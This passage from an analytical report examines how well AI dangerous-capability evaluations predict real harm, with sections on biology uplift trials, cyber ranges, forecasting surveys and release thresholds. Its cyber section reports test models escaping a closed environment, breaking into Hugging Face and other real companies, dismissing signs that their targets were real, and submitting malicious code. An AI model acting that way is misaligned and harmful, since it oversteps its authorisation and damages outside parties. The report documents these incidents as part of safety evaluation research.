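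Most participants in one part of that exercise also thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust such opinions, because people without models became more convinced over time that a model would have helped, while people with models lost confidence in the models.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the company's threshold for helping to create new weapons, but wants the company to specify what result would have changed its conclusion. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden improvement in time. His doubt seems reasonable because a few graders scoring written plans cannot tell when someone might first carry one out.

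### Waiting for a trial of newer models

No laboratory trial of a 2026 model, with either novices or experts, appears to have been published by early December 2026. Trials with experts are harder to run. METR explains in its post that experts are harder to recruit than students, that success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and that the work needs closer oversight because its results could be dangerous.

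Developers have to decide without this evidence. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. No laboratory trial has shown that any model can do this. But the novice trial cannot rule it out, because it tested models more than a year older, and the reanalysis suggests that some of the obstacles those novices faced are now gone.

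Benchmarks are moving closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that scientific papers tend to leave out. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes another recent evaluation, which measured how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself on harmless organisms. The workflow was simulated, so the model never had to deal with a contaminated sample or a machine that behaved unexpectedly.

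## Cyberattacks: test scores against real intrusions

Like simulated laboratories, simulated computer networks are easier than real ones, mainly because nobody is defending the networks. But criminals and spies attack real networks every day, so researchers can compare test scores with actual intrusions, which they cannot do for engineered biological viruses.

### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

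*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Some consist of capture-the-flag exercises, which are isolated puzzles. Cybench, for example, has 40 from four competitions. Every puzzle has a solution, but a real attacker may pick a target with no way in. The attacker also usually has to link dozens of steps across several computers.

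Other benchmarks use flaws that people have already found in real software. In CyberGym, the model gets descriptions of 1,507 such flaws and must use each one to crash the program. ExploitBench and ExploitGym require an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The descriptions save the model from having to find the flaws. ExploitGym also switches off the software's standard protections, while ExploitBench leaves them on, so their scores are not directly comparable. ExploitGym's designers estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws allow the kind of attack it requires, so Epoch AI counts 65 per cent as a perfect score.

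A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Attacking a range is more like a real intrusion than solving a puzzle is, but this range has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

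The lack of defenders can greatly inflate the results. Suppose a model takes over the range in 30 per cent of its attempts. Suppose also, with an invented figure, that each step in a defended network carries a 5 per cent chance of an alert that ends the attack. The chance of a takeover is then

0.30 × 0.95³² ≈ 6 per cent

Repeated attempts also help less against a defended network. On the range, ten attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one takeover. In a real company, the first failure might alert the staff, who could then block the attacker's access.

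### What Mythos Preview scored

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited access to it. AISI found that the model solved 73 per cent of its expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

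The model failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. The journalist Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

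Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement on The Last Ones precisely. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, chance would give the newer one at least six of those successes about 18 per cent of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation for the whole improvement.

AISI concluded that the first version could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Performance was still rising when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens, so the result is a lower bound even on the range. AISI expects that ranges without defences will soon be unable to distinguish between the best models, and plans to build ranges with active monitoring and intrusion response.

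### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI put its benchmarks on a single scale and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The version Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Claims that the two models were equally capable had often relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored near the top.

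Most of these benchmarks measure the ability to exploit flaws. The best models had already saturated every public benchmark that Epoch AI found for detecting flaws in source code, so it used public records of flaws instead. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May.

The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them.

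The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already scanned it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but curl may have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little. Researchers could compare old and new models more clearly by giving them the same code and budget, then counting the flaws that experts confirm.

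Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Both save time for the people who check each report. A benchmark that counted only the flaws found would not measure this advantage.

### When the targets were real

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and AISI disclosed that models under test had acted against real outside systems. OpenAI (2026) reported first, describing the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed, after a search of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, but found nothing else as serious. AISI's *Incident Report* describes actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in AISI's own tests. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model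 hacked another company* (2026) and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) cover the other two companies.

| Who disclosed it | How the models reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited an unknown flaw to leave a closed test environment | They entered Hugging Face, whose staff detected and stopped them |
| Anthropic | A test partner's environment was open by mistake | Four incidents in seven runs; in the first three, the two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed |
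| AISI | AISI allowed access on purpose | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs; the most serious attempts failed |
| Meta | The same partner's environment was open by mistake | A model exploited a flaw in an outside service |
| Google | The same partner's environment was open by mistake | A model entered three companies, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |

OpenAI argues from its incident that the abilities measured on cyber ranges carry over to real settings. The Hugging Face case is good evidence for this, because the models used previously unknown flaws against a company that was running normally. The Anthropic and Google cases involved simpler weaknesses, such as poor passwords. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, argues that long-standing security basics still decide the outcome. AISI's experience partly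 supports this, since a human reviewer refused the malicious code that one model submitted to a public software project. But AISI adds that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert.

We can't calculate a success rate from any of these cases. The seven runs came from a total of more than 141,000, most of which never involved an attempt on a real system. AISI's ten runs out of 122 all came from one task, and a faulty prompt sometimes made that task look impossible to solve within the rules. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company. If one system in 5,000 is weak enough to enter, an attacker who tries 9,000 systems has about an 83 per cent chance of getting into at least one, while an attacker who tries a single chosen system will almost certainly fail.

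A low score on a hard test is therefore weak evidence of safety. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero on a difficult simulated attack built by Irregular, the partner in the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents. The models that later entered real companies' systems may have been newer versions. Even so, a model that cannot complete a long attack on a difficult network may still be able to enter a company's systems through a weak password. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a low score is reassuring only if a model would have to be able to pass the test to cause the harm, and this test does not meet that condition.

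The attacks also happened without one step in the chain from test score to mass harm, because nobody intended to attack these companies. Anthropic at first attributed its cases mainly to faulty test environments and to models that believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

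A capability score does not measure that recklessness. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. So the risk of an accidental attack can fall from one model to the next even if hacking ability rises. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the recreation really was a simulation. The original tests also ran without some of the safeguards on released models, so they are better evidence of what a model can do than of what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

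### AI in criminal attacks

Evidence from actual attackers is harder to interpret because attackers do not publish their methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations of break-ins and on misuse of Google's models. It reports that attackers, like other users, mostly use models for research and troubleshooting. It also describes a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

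In Google's most striking case, criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and planned to use it against many victims. Google found the exploit first and may have prevented the attack. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped the criminals, but it inferred this from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. It does not think the model was Gemini, and researchers cannot connect the case to a test score without knowing which model it was.

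This kind of evidence will miss some attackers. A careful attacker could remove the comments, and one who runs a downloaded model leaves no records with the model's developer. The code's style could also make AI's contribution look larger than it was, since a criminal might use a model to tidy up code that a person wrote.

Broad statistics have the opposite weakness, because they cover many attacks but seldom identify AI's part in them. In Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, announced in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), software flaws were the way in for 31 per cent of breaches, overtaking stolen login details for the first time. Verizon says AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from months to hours. But according to Particle.news' *Verizon’s 2026 DBIR Finds Software Flaw Exploits Now Lead Most Breaches*, the company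 thinks AI has so far mainly automated and scaled up known techniques.

The 31 per cent covers every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, attributes the 31 per cent to AI-assisted attacks in its headline. Verizon's study covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, but even a sample that large cannot separate AI's effect from other causes if nobody records which attackers used AI.

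Another plausible cause is an increase in unfixed flaws. Tenable, a security company, cites Verizon's findings that organisations fully fix only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to exploit, and that the number they had to fix rose by nearly 50 per cent in 2025. More unfixed flaws would lead to more break-ins even if attackers had no new tools. Computer Weekly also points out that Verizon collected the data before Mythos Preview's release, so the figures cannot reflect the effect of that release.

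### What counts as an AI-enabled attack

Even a closely studied attack can be hard to classify. Suppose attackers steal $6 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, and one of their many steps is to hijack an AI tool that the exchange runs.

Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to count the theft as AI-enabled, because the attackers went through an AI tool but may not have needed a model of their own.

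A capability score is meant to predict what attackers can do with a model's help. But a company's own AI tool can be dangerous because it has access to important accounts, even if the model behind it scores badly on every hacking test. If a validation study counted thefts through such tools as harm from capable models, this would weaken the association between scores and harm, or create a false one if companies adopt more AI tools in the same years that scores rise.

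A theft of that size would also make financial losses a poor measure of the trend, because one event could dominate a year's total. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* covers a survey by IBM. The hypothetical theft would equal 1,000 breaches at the average cost in that headline. An average also leaves out the number of breaches, so it could rise while total losses fell, for instance if defenders got better at stopping small attacks.

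### Help for defenders

A model that finds flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, reported that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks. This is a partner's own account, with no comparison group. CSIS gives two other examples. In a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, AI systems found 18 unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

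Finding a flaw protects people only once they install a repair. The time during which attackers can use it is roughly

exposed time = time until repair − time until attackers have an exploit

Systems are not exposed if companies install a repair before attackers build an exploit. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies take 40 days to install a repair and attackers take 60 days to build an exploit. A model that cuts the attackers' time to one day leaves systems exposed for 39 days. If the same model also helps companies install repairs in five days, systems are exposed for only four. The model's score for exploiting flaws is the same in both cases. Epoch AI similarly concludes that wide access to Mythos Preview would require much faster repairs to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

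The balance will also differ between victims. A software company with its own security team can use a new model at once, while a small hospital may depend on a supplier to repair old equipment. Overall harm could therefore fall even as harm to the least protected organisations rose. Existing scores are little help in predicting this, because only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, explicitly tests defence, by having models write rules for detecting attacks.

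### Data for a trial-level association

Cybersecurity has plenty of test scores and real attacks, but plotting one against the other would not give a trial-level association, which requires comparing each model's effect with a control group. Scores and attacks may both rise over time for unrelated reasons. Developers also restrict the models that score highest, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the restrictions work, the most capable models will appear to cause the least harm, and readers of the graph could conclude that high-scoring models are safe. Doctors face the reverse problem when they give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, because the drug can then appear to cause deaths that were due to the illness.

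Researchers could randomly assign models to penetration testers, since they can't assign them to criminals. Companies would authorise the attacks and keep their usual defenders on duty. Some testers would work with one of several models and others with none, and researchers would record how many got in, how long they took and whether anyone noticed. They could then compare each model's effect on intrusions with its benchmark score. AISI's plan to track AI-assisted penetration testing on real systems is a step towards this, though it would need a comparison group.

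Researchers would need a separate trial to measure how a model affects defenders. When a developer cannot give every applicant early access, it could choose at random which companies go first, then compare breaches among companies that have the model and those still waiting. Suppose 2 per cent of companies suffer a serious breach each year, and the model halves that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group. They would need far fewer companies to measure how quickly security patches are installed, but patching time would be another surrogate, and they would have to check that faster patching leads to fewer breaches.

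Volunteers for such trials may be better defended than the companies criminals choose, so researchers would also need better records of real attacks. A useful record would identify the model and version, the steps it helped with, whether its safeguards were active, and how long the victim had left the exploited flaw unrepaired. The records would also need to cover failed attempts, because researchers can't tell from successful break-ins alone whether attackers became more skilled or tried more often. Developers have some of this information in their usage logs, and victims, investigators and insurers have other parts, so somebody would have to combine them.

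## When the final harm cannot be observed

Researchers can improve their records of cyberattacks because cyberattacks keep happening. In biology, nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with the help of an AI model, so researchers have no data on the last step, from laboratory success to mass harm.

Drug regulators have the same problem with medicines against biological weapons. Smallpox no longer infects anyone, and exposing volunteers to anthrax would be unethical, so researchers cannot run trials to measure how many lives a drug saves.

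### Approving drugs from animal studies

In 2002 the FDA adopted regulations known as the Animal Rule. They allow it to approve a drug that has never been shown to work in patients if animal studies make it "reasonably likely" to help them, the same phrase the agency uses for surrogates in accelerated approval. The rule covers only serious conditions caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances, and only when a human trial is impossible or unethical and the drug has no other route to approval. The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* gives four conditions:

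1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does harm and how the drug prevents it.
2. The drug works in more than one species expected to respond as people do, or in a single species that researchers know to be a good model for people.
3. The animal study measures something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival.
4. Data from animals and people allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

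The company must still show that the drug is safe in people. If an outbreak or attack later makes a human study possible, the company must run one. Until then, it must tell patients that the evidence of benefit comes only from animals. The FDA lists 19 approvals under the rule between 2003 and 2024.

The FDA approved tecovirimat, an antiviral drug, for smallpox in 2018. According to the FDA's fact sheet *TPOXX (tecovirimat)*, researchers could not easily use the smallpox virus even in animals, so they infected monkeys with the monkeypox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox. More of the treated animals survived.

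European regulators also accepted the animal evidence for tecovirimat as a treatment for mpox. The FDA did not, because mpox was already circulating in Africa, where researchers could test the drug. Outbreaks later led to four placebo-controlled trials, in which tecovirimat did not heal patients' lesions faster than placebo. In March 2026 the EMA recommended ending its use for mpox but kept the approval for smallpox.

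Late treatment may explain the failure. When monkeys got the drug four days after infection, 83 per cent survived, compared with 50 per cent at six days and none without treatment. Patients in the trials started it six to nine days after their symptoms began, on average. The trials also measured healing, whereas the animal studies measured survival. EMA reasonably concludes that the results may not apply to smallpox. But the smallpox approval rests partly on studies of monkeys infected with the same virus that the drug failed to treat in people, so the trials still weaken the case for approval.

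The antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which the FDA approved for plague under the same rule in 2015, has done better. *A trial of ciprofloxacin vs aminoglycoside-ciprofloxacin for bubonic plague* (Randremanana, Raberahona and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a standard treatment in 222 infected patients in Madagascar. Treatment failed in 10 of the 111 patients who took ciprofloxacin alone and 9 of the 111 who had injections of another antibiotic first. Both groups took ciprofloxacin, so the trial could not compare it with no treatment, but 4 per cent of the patients died, whereas bubonic plague killed more than 75 per cent before antibiotics.

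### Which conditions have a counterpart in AI

The FDA wrote these conditions for drugs, and applying them to AI is an inference.

| Condition for a drug | Closest counterpart for a biological evaluation | How far researchers can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A well-understood mechanism | A threat model that identifies what stops attackers and how a model would help them past it | Partly; researchers still disagree about what stopped the novices in the laboratory trial |
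| More than one species | Several harmless tasks, where success at some predicts success at others | Feasible |
| An outcome such as survival | Mass harm in a safe substitute for the real world | Not at all |
| An effective human dose | Evidence that volunteers use the model as much and as skilfully as attackers would | Partly, from developers' usage records |

For the second condition, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that performance on a harmless task should predict performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 before researchers extrapolate from it to a dangerous task. A task could meet this threshold while leaving almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. The bone density researchers, who were predicting fractures directly, cited a target of 0.65.

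The third condition matters most here. An animal study follows a disease to death or recovery, but not in humans, while an uplift trial studies humans but ends with their laboratory work. Adding more harmless tasks would make the laboratory result more reliable, but the trial would still not measure the later steps towards mass harm.

The Animal Rule is also a poor precedent for releasing a model because of a low score. The rule accepts animal evidence that a drug works, but not that it is safe, and a low score is used as evidence of safety. The rule is a better precedent for adding safeguards, since nobody can test their benefit in a real attack. A developer could not cite the absence of pandemics to skip a laboratory trial, because researchers can run one safely, just as the FDA would not accept animal data for mpox.

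### Forecasts of the trial and of an outbreak

Researchers who lack data can also ask well-informed people for probabilities. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey about the laboratory trial of 153 novices. The 77 respondents were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

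Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 12 per cent of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 per cent with models. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent, while the virologists' medians were 30 and 40 per cent. The groups were small, but the virologists' answers suggest that being expert in a skill does not make someone good at predicting how well beginners will do.

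Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median fell to 0.2 per cent; 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

The survey's respondents then estimated outbreak risk under hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026. For a fivefold uplift, with 25 per cent of participants succeeding with models and 5 per cent without, the median estimate roughly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half the participants succeeded, it was 1.3 per cent. These answers give an estimate of how outbreak risk changes with trial results, but it is based on opinions rather than observed outbreaks.

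Risk may rise more slowly than uplift because the question covered every outbreak that people cause, including laboratory accidents. Suppose that novices of the kind in the trial account for a third of the 0.3 per cent, and that their share grows in proportion to their success:

fivefold uplift: 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7 per cent

tenfold uplift: 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2 per cent

These figures are close to the survey's medians, although the respondents may not have reasoned this way.

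One reason to distrust the slope is that the same people had just overestimated the success rate with models by a factor of five. Their outbreak forecasts are also much harder to check, because an event with a 0.3 per cent chance each year happens about once in 330 years. And they disagreed widely, with the middle half of the first forecasts running from 0.005 to 1 per cent. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then respondents had seen one another's answers, and people can converge without becoming more accurate.

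Someone asked to imagine that models gave a fivefold uplift in 2026 might reasonably conclude that AI is advancing faster than expected, and raise their estimate of the risk for 2028 for that reason too. The slope would then overstate the effect of the uplift itself.

Respondents' real revisions were smaller than their hypothetical ones. By the calculation above, learning that the success rate was 5 per cent rather than 27 should have cut the estimated risk by more than half, but the median estimate fell by only a third. An expectation of rapid improvement does not explain this, since the median forecast for a repeat of the trial was only 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Medians from different questions need not fit together exactly, but the mismatch suggests that people are unsure how much a laboratory result should matter.

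### Multiplying the steps

Respondents lowered their forecasts of an outbreak much less than their forecasts of whether novices could make a virus, presumably because an attacker has other obstacles to overcome. A risk model estimates the chance of getting past each obstacle and multiplies those chances together. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts give a range for how much a given benchmark score would change each factor. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from those ranges to produce a range for the total risk.

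*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to biological attacks, which it divides into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Language models help most with planning, which depends on information, whereas obtaining materials and spreading the agent depend more on physical resources and practical skill. Even a large improvement in planning may therefore add little to the risk while the physical stages remain very difficult.

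An invented example shows how this can happen. A thousand people attempt an attack, of whom ten have laboratory training. Nine in ten of the trained people can write a workable plan without help, and one in ten of those with a plan can carry it out. Among the 990 untrained people, 5 per cent can write a plan, and only one planner in 10,000 can carry it out. A model then raises the untrained people's success at planning to 90 per cent. The expected number of successful attacks is

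without the model: 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 990 × 0.05 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.90

with the model: 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 990 × 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.99

About fifteen times as many people have a workable plan, but the number of attacks rises by only 9 per cent, because nearly everyone the model helps fails at the next step. Multiplying the averages for all 1,000 people, and assuming that planners would carry out their plans as often as before, would have predicted fifteen times as many attacks. Anterola and colleagues avoid this mistake by making separate estimates for each type of attacker.

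### When the hardest step gets easier

The reassurance disappears if something else helps with the limiting step. Suppose automated laboratory equipment lets one untrained planner in 100 carry out a plan, instead of one in 10,000. Then

equipment alone: 0.9 + 990 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 1.4

equipment and model: 0.9 + 990 × 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 9.8

The model that added 9 per cent now multiplies the number of attacks by seven, though its abilities have not changed. A developer's judgement that a model is safe can therefore become wrong because another company later releases a product.

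A step may also be easier than it looks because there are several ways to complete it. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker can obtain or spread an agent by more than one route. If an attacker has three independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

A model that includes only one route would underestimate that step by nearly two thirds.

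Technology can also remove a step. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled attackers of differing power and found that when an attack takes many steps, the most likely culprit is a powerful attacker, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. With fewer steps, weak attackers quickly become the more likely culprits. Suppose a government programme completes each step 90 per cent of the time, and 10,000 amateurs each complete each step 10 per cent of the time. Over seven steps, the expected number of successes is 0.48 for the programme and 0.001 for all the amateurs combined. Over four steps, it is 0.66 for the programme and 1 for the amateurs.

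*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) judges that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of seven steps easier. Doubling the chance of success at each of those four steps would multiply the overall chance of success by 16. The paper describes its judgement as subjective and does not measure how much easier any step becomes.

Other evidence that the physical barriers are weakening is also indirect. Anterola and colleagues cite software that helps non-experts design gene-editing experiments and a system that guides laboratory work through smart glasses and robots. They stress that none of this work demonstrates a complete weapon, but they think the protection from physical barriers is temporary. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which AI models generated thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers made and tested nearly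 300, and 16 worked. The study needed expert staff and extensive laboratory screening, so it is better evidence about what a well-equipped laboratory could do than about what novices could do.

### From a trial result to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) contains the most complete attempt to connect an uplift trial to mass harm. Its model covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. The model has six factors: the number of people with a given education, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

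Righetti models what would follow if a trial found that AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI could also help write satisfactory attack plans. The model assumes that easier attacks would attract more attempts, so it doubles the share of capable graduates who would try. Without further safeguards, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave median estimates with smaller increases, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent for the yearly chance and from 2,000 to 8,000 for expected deaths.

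The laboratory trial nearly ruled out an effect of that size for mid-2025 models, since the upper end of its pooled interval implied a gain of about nine percentage points. But its volunteers worked with a harmless virus and did not plan an attack, and newer models may help more.

Righetti's 90 per cent ranges are very wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI capabilities and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with them. Errors build up when uncertain factors are multiplied. If each of six factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about

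3^√6 ≈ 15

The sevenfold increase is less uncertain than either of the two estimates it is based on, because some of the uncertainty, such as how often an attack would become an epidemic, affects both in the same way. The overlap between their ranges therefore does not mean that AI might make no difference.

Righetti estimates an increase of about 0.9 percentage points a year, the reviewers estimate 0.5, and the survey respondents estimated 0.4 for a fivefold uplift. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears because they concern different kinds of outbreak and different amounts of uplift, they all depend on judgement, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run both surveys.

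### Past attacks as a base rate

History offers few cases against which to check these judgements. Scientists interviewed for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study, could name only one large-scale misuse of research, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the letters could not have started an epidemic, and Righetti treats anthrax as a separate threat. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that states have done more, with Germany using biological weapons against animals in the First World War and Japan using plague to cause an epidemic in China in the Second.

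The base rate therefore depends on which events count. For epidemics that individuals or small groups start with an engineered virus, the number of known cases is zero. Even 50 years without one would reveal little about the yearly risk:

chance of no epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year = 0.9985⁵⁰ ≈ 93 per cent

chance of no epidemic at 1 per cent a year = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61 per cent

Half a century without the harm is likely at either rate, so the record cannot distinguish between Righetti's estimates for worlds with and without the AI capabilities. By the same calculation, several years without the harm after the release of a capable model would be almost no evidence that the model was safe.

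Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can test a biological risk model against outcomes, although researchers can at least partly do so for cyberattacks. They decline to propose a numerical risk limit for biology until experts produce better estimates for the physical stages.

The past rate is also a poor guide to the future unless researchers know why it was low. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who described nine factors that keep biological weapons rare and emphasised how hard such weapons are to make. If difficulty is the main reason, a model that removes it could raise the rate. If the main reason is that very few people want to start an epidemic, the rate might stay low even with much better models. Data on failed and abandoned attempts would help researchers distinguish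 these explanations by showing how many people tried and which step stopped them.

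## When a result justifies release or restriction

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could collect data on real-world harm. They have a test score, a rough idea from before the test of how likely the model was to be dangerous, and some sense of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### What low and high scores are worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of models like the new one are dangerous, meaning that they would give attackers meaningful help without added safeguards. On the developer's test, 95 per cent of dangerous models score high, but so do 60 per cent of harmless ones. That many false alarms is plausible in biology, where models outscore experts on most benchmarks but no laboratory trial has found a clear benefit to the people using them. The risk that the model is dangerous is then

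after a high score: (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15 per cent

after a low score: (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 1.4 per cent

A high score raises the risk by half, while a low score divides it by about seven. But the low score is this informative only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. If weak elicitation means that only 70 per cent of dangerous models score high, then

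after a low score: (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 7.7 per cent

Weak elicitation would probably lower the scores of harmless models too. If their rate of high scores fell in the same proportion, to 44 per cent, the risk after a low score would be about 5.6 per cent.

Restricting the model is worthwhile when

risk × loss avoided > cost of restriction, which means risk > cost of restriction / loss avoided

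If the loss from restricting a model is one twentieth of the loss avoided, the developer should restrict any model with a risk above 5 per cent. The similar calculation for the virology benchmark counted the loss from restriction only when the model turned out to be safe. This one counts it whether or not the model is safe, which barely changes the threshold.

| Result | Risk that the model is dangerous | Decision |
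|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | Restrict |
| High score, good elicitation | 15% | Restrict |
| Low score, good elicitation | 1.4% | Release |
| High score, weak elicitation | 11% | Restrict |
| Low score, weak elicitation | 7.7% | Restrict |

The developer would restrict this model without testing it, so a high score doesn't change the decision. A low score reverses the decision only if elicitation was good, so a test with weak elicitation can't affect it.

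With good elicitation, the test can change the developer's decision when the starting risk is between about 3 and 30 per cent. With weak elicitation, that range shrinks to about 4 to 7 per cent. Outside the range, the developer would make the same choice whatever the score.

Saturation has a similar effect. Once every model scores high, a high score no longer changes the initial risk estimate of 10 per cent. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an early 2025 article in Transformer, anticipated this problem. At the time, companies implicitly relied on low scores to justify releases. Without those scores, the argument depends on the initial estimate, which is a matter of judgement.

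A restriction also prevents only part of the loss, because some attackers will get past the safeguards and others will use a different model. If it prevents a quarter of the loss, the threshold for restricting rises from 5 to 20 per cent, and even a high score no longer justifies a restriction.

### Releases that a developer can undo

A developer can add safeguards to a model or withdraw it while the model runs only on the developer's own computers, but not after publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

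Suppose people would use the model for two years, and the cost of restricting it and the possible loss from releasing it would both build up evenly over that time. Suppose also that an uplift trial would show after six months whether the model is dangerous. If the developer hosts the model, releasing it during the trial risks a quarter of the total loss, and restricting it incurs a quarter of the total cost. The ratio of cost to loss is unchanged, so the threshold stays at 5 per cent.

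Publishing the weights risks the whole loss, because the trial's result would come too late. Waiting costs six months of restriction, plus the other eighteen months if the model proves dangerous. If two years of restriction cost 1 and the loss is 20, waiting is better when

risk × 20 > 0.25 + risk × 0.75, which means risk > 1.3 per cent

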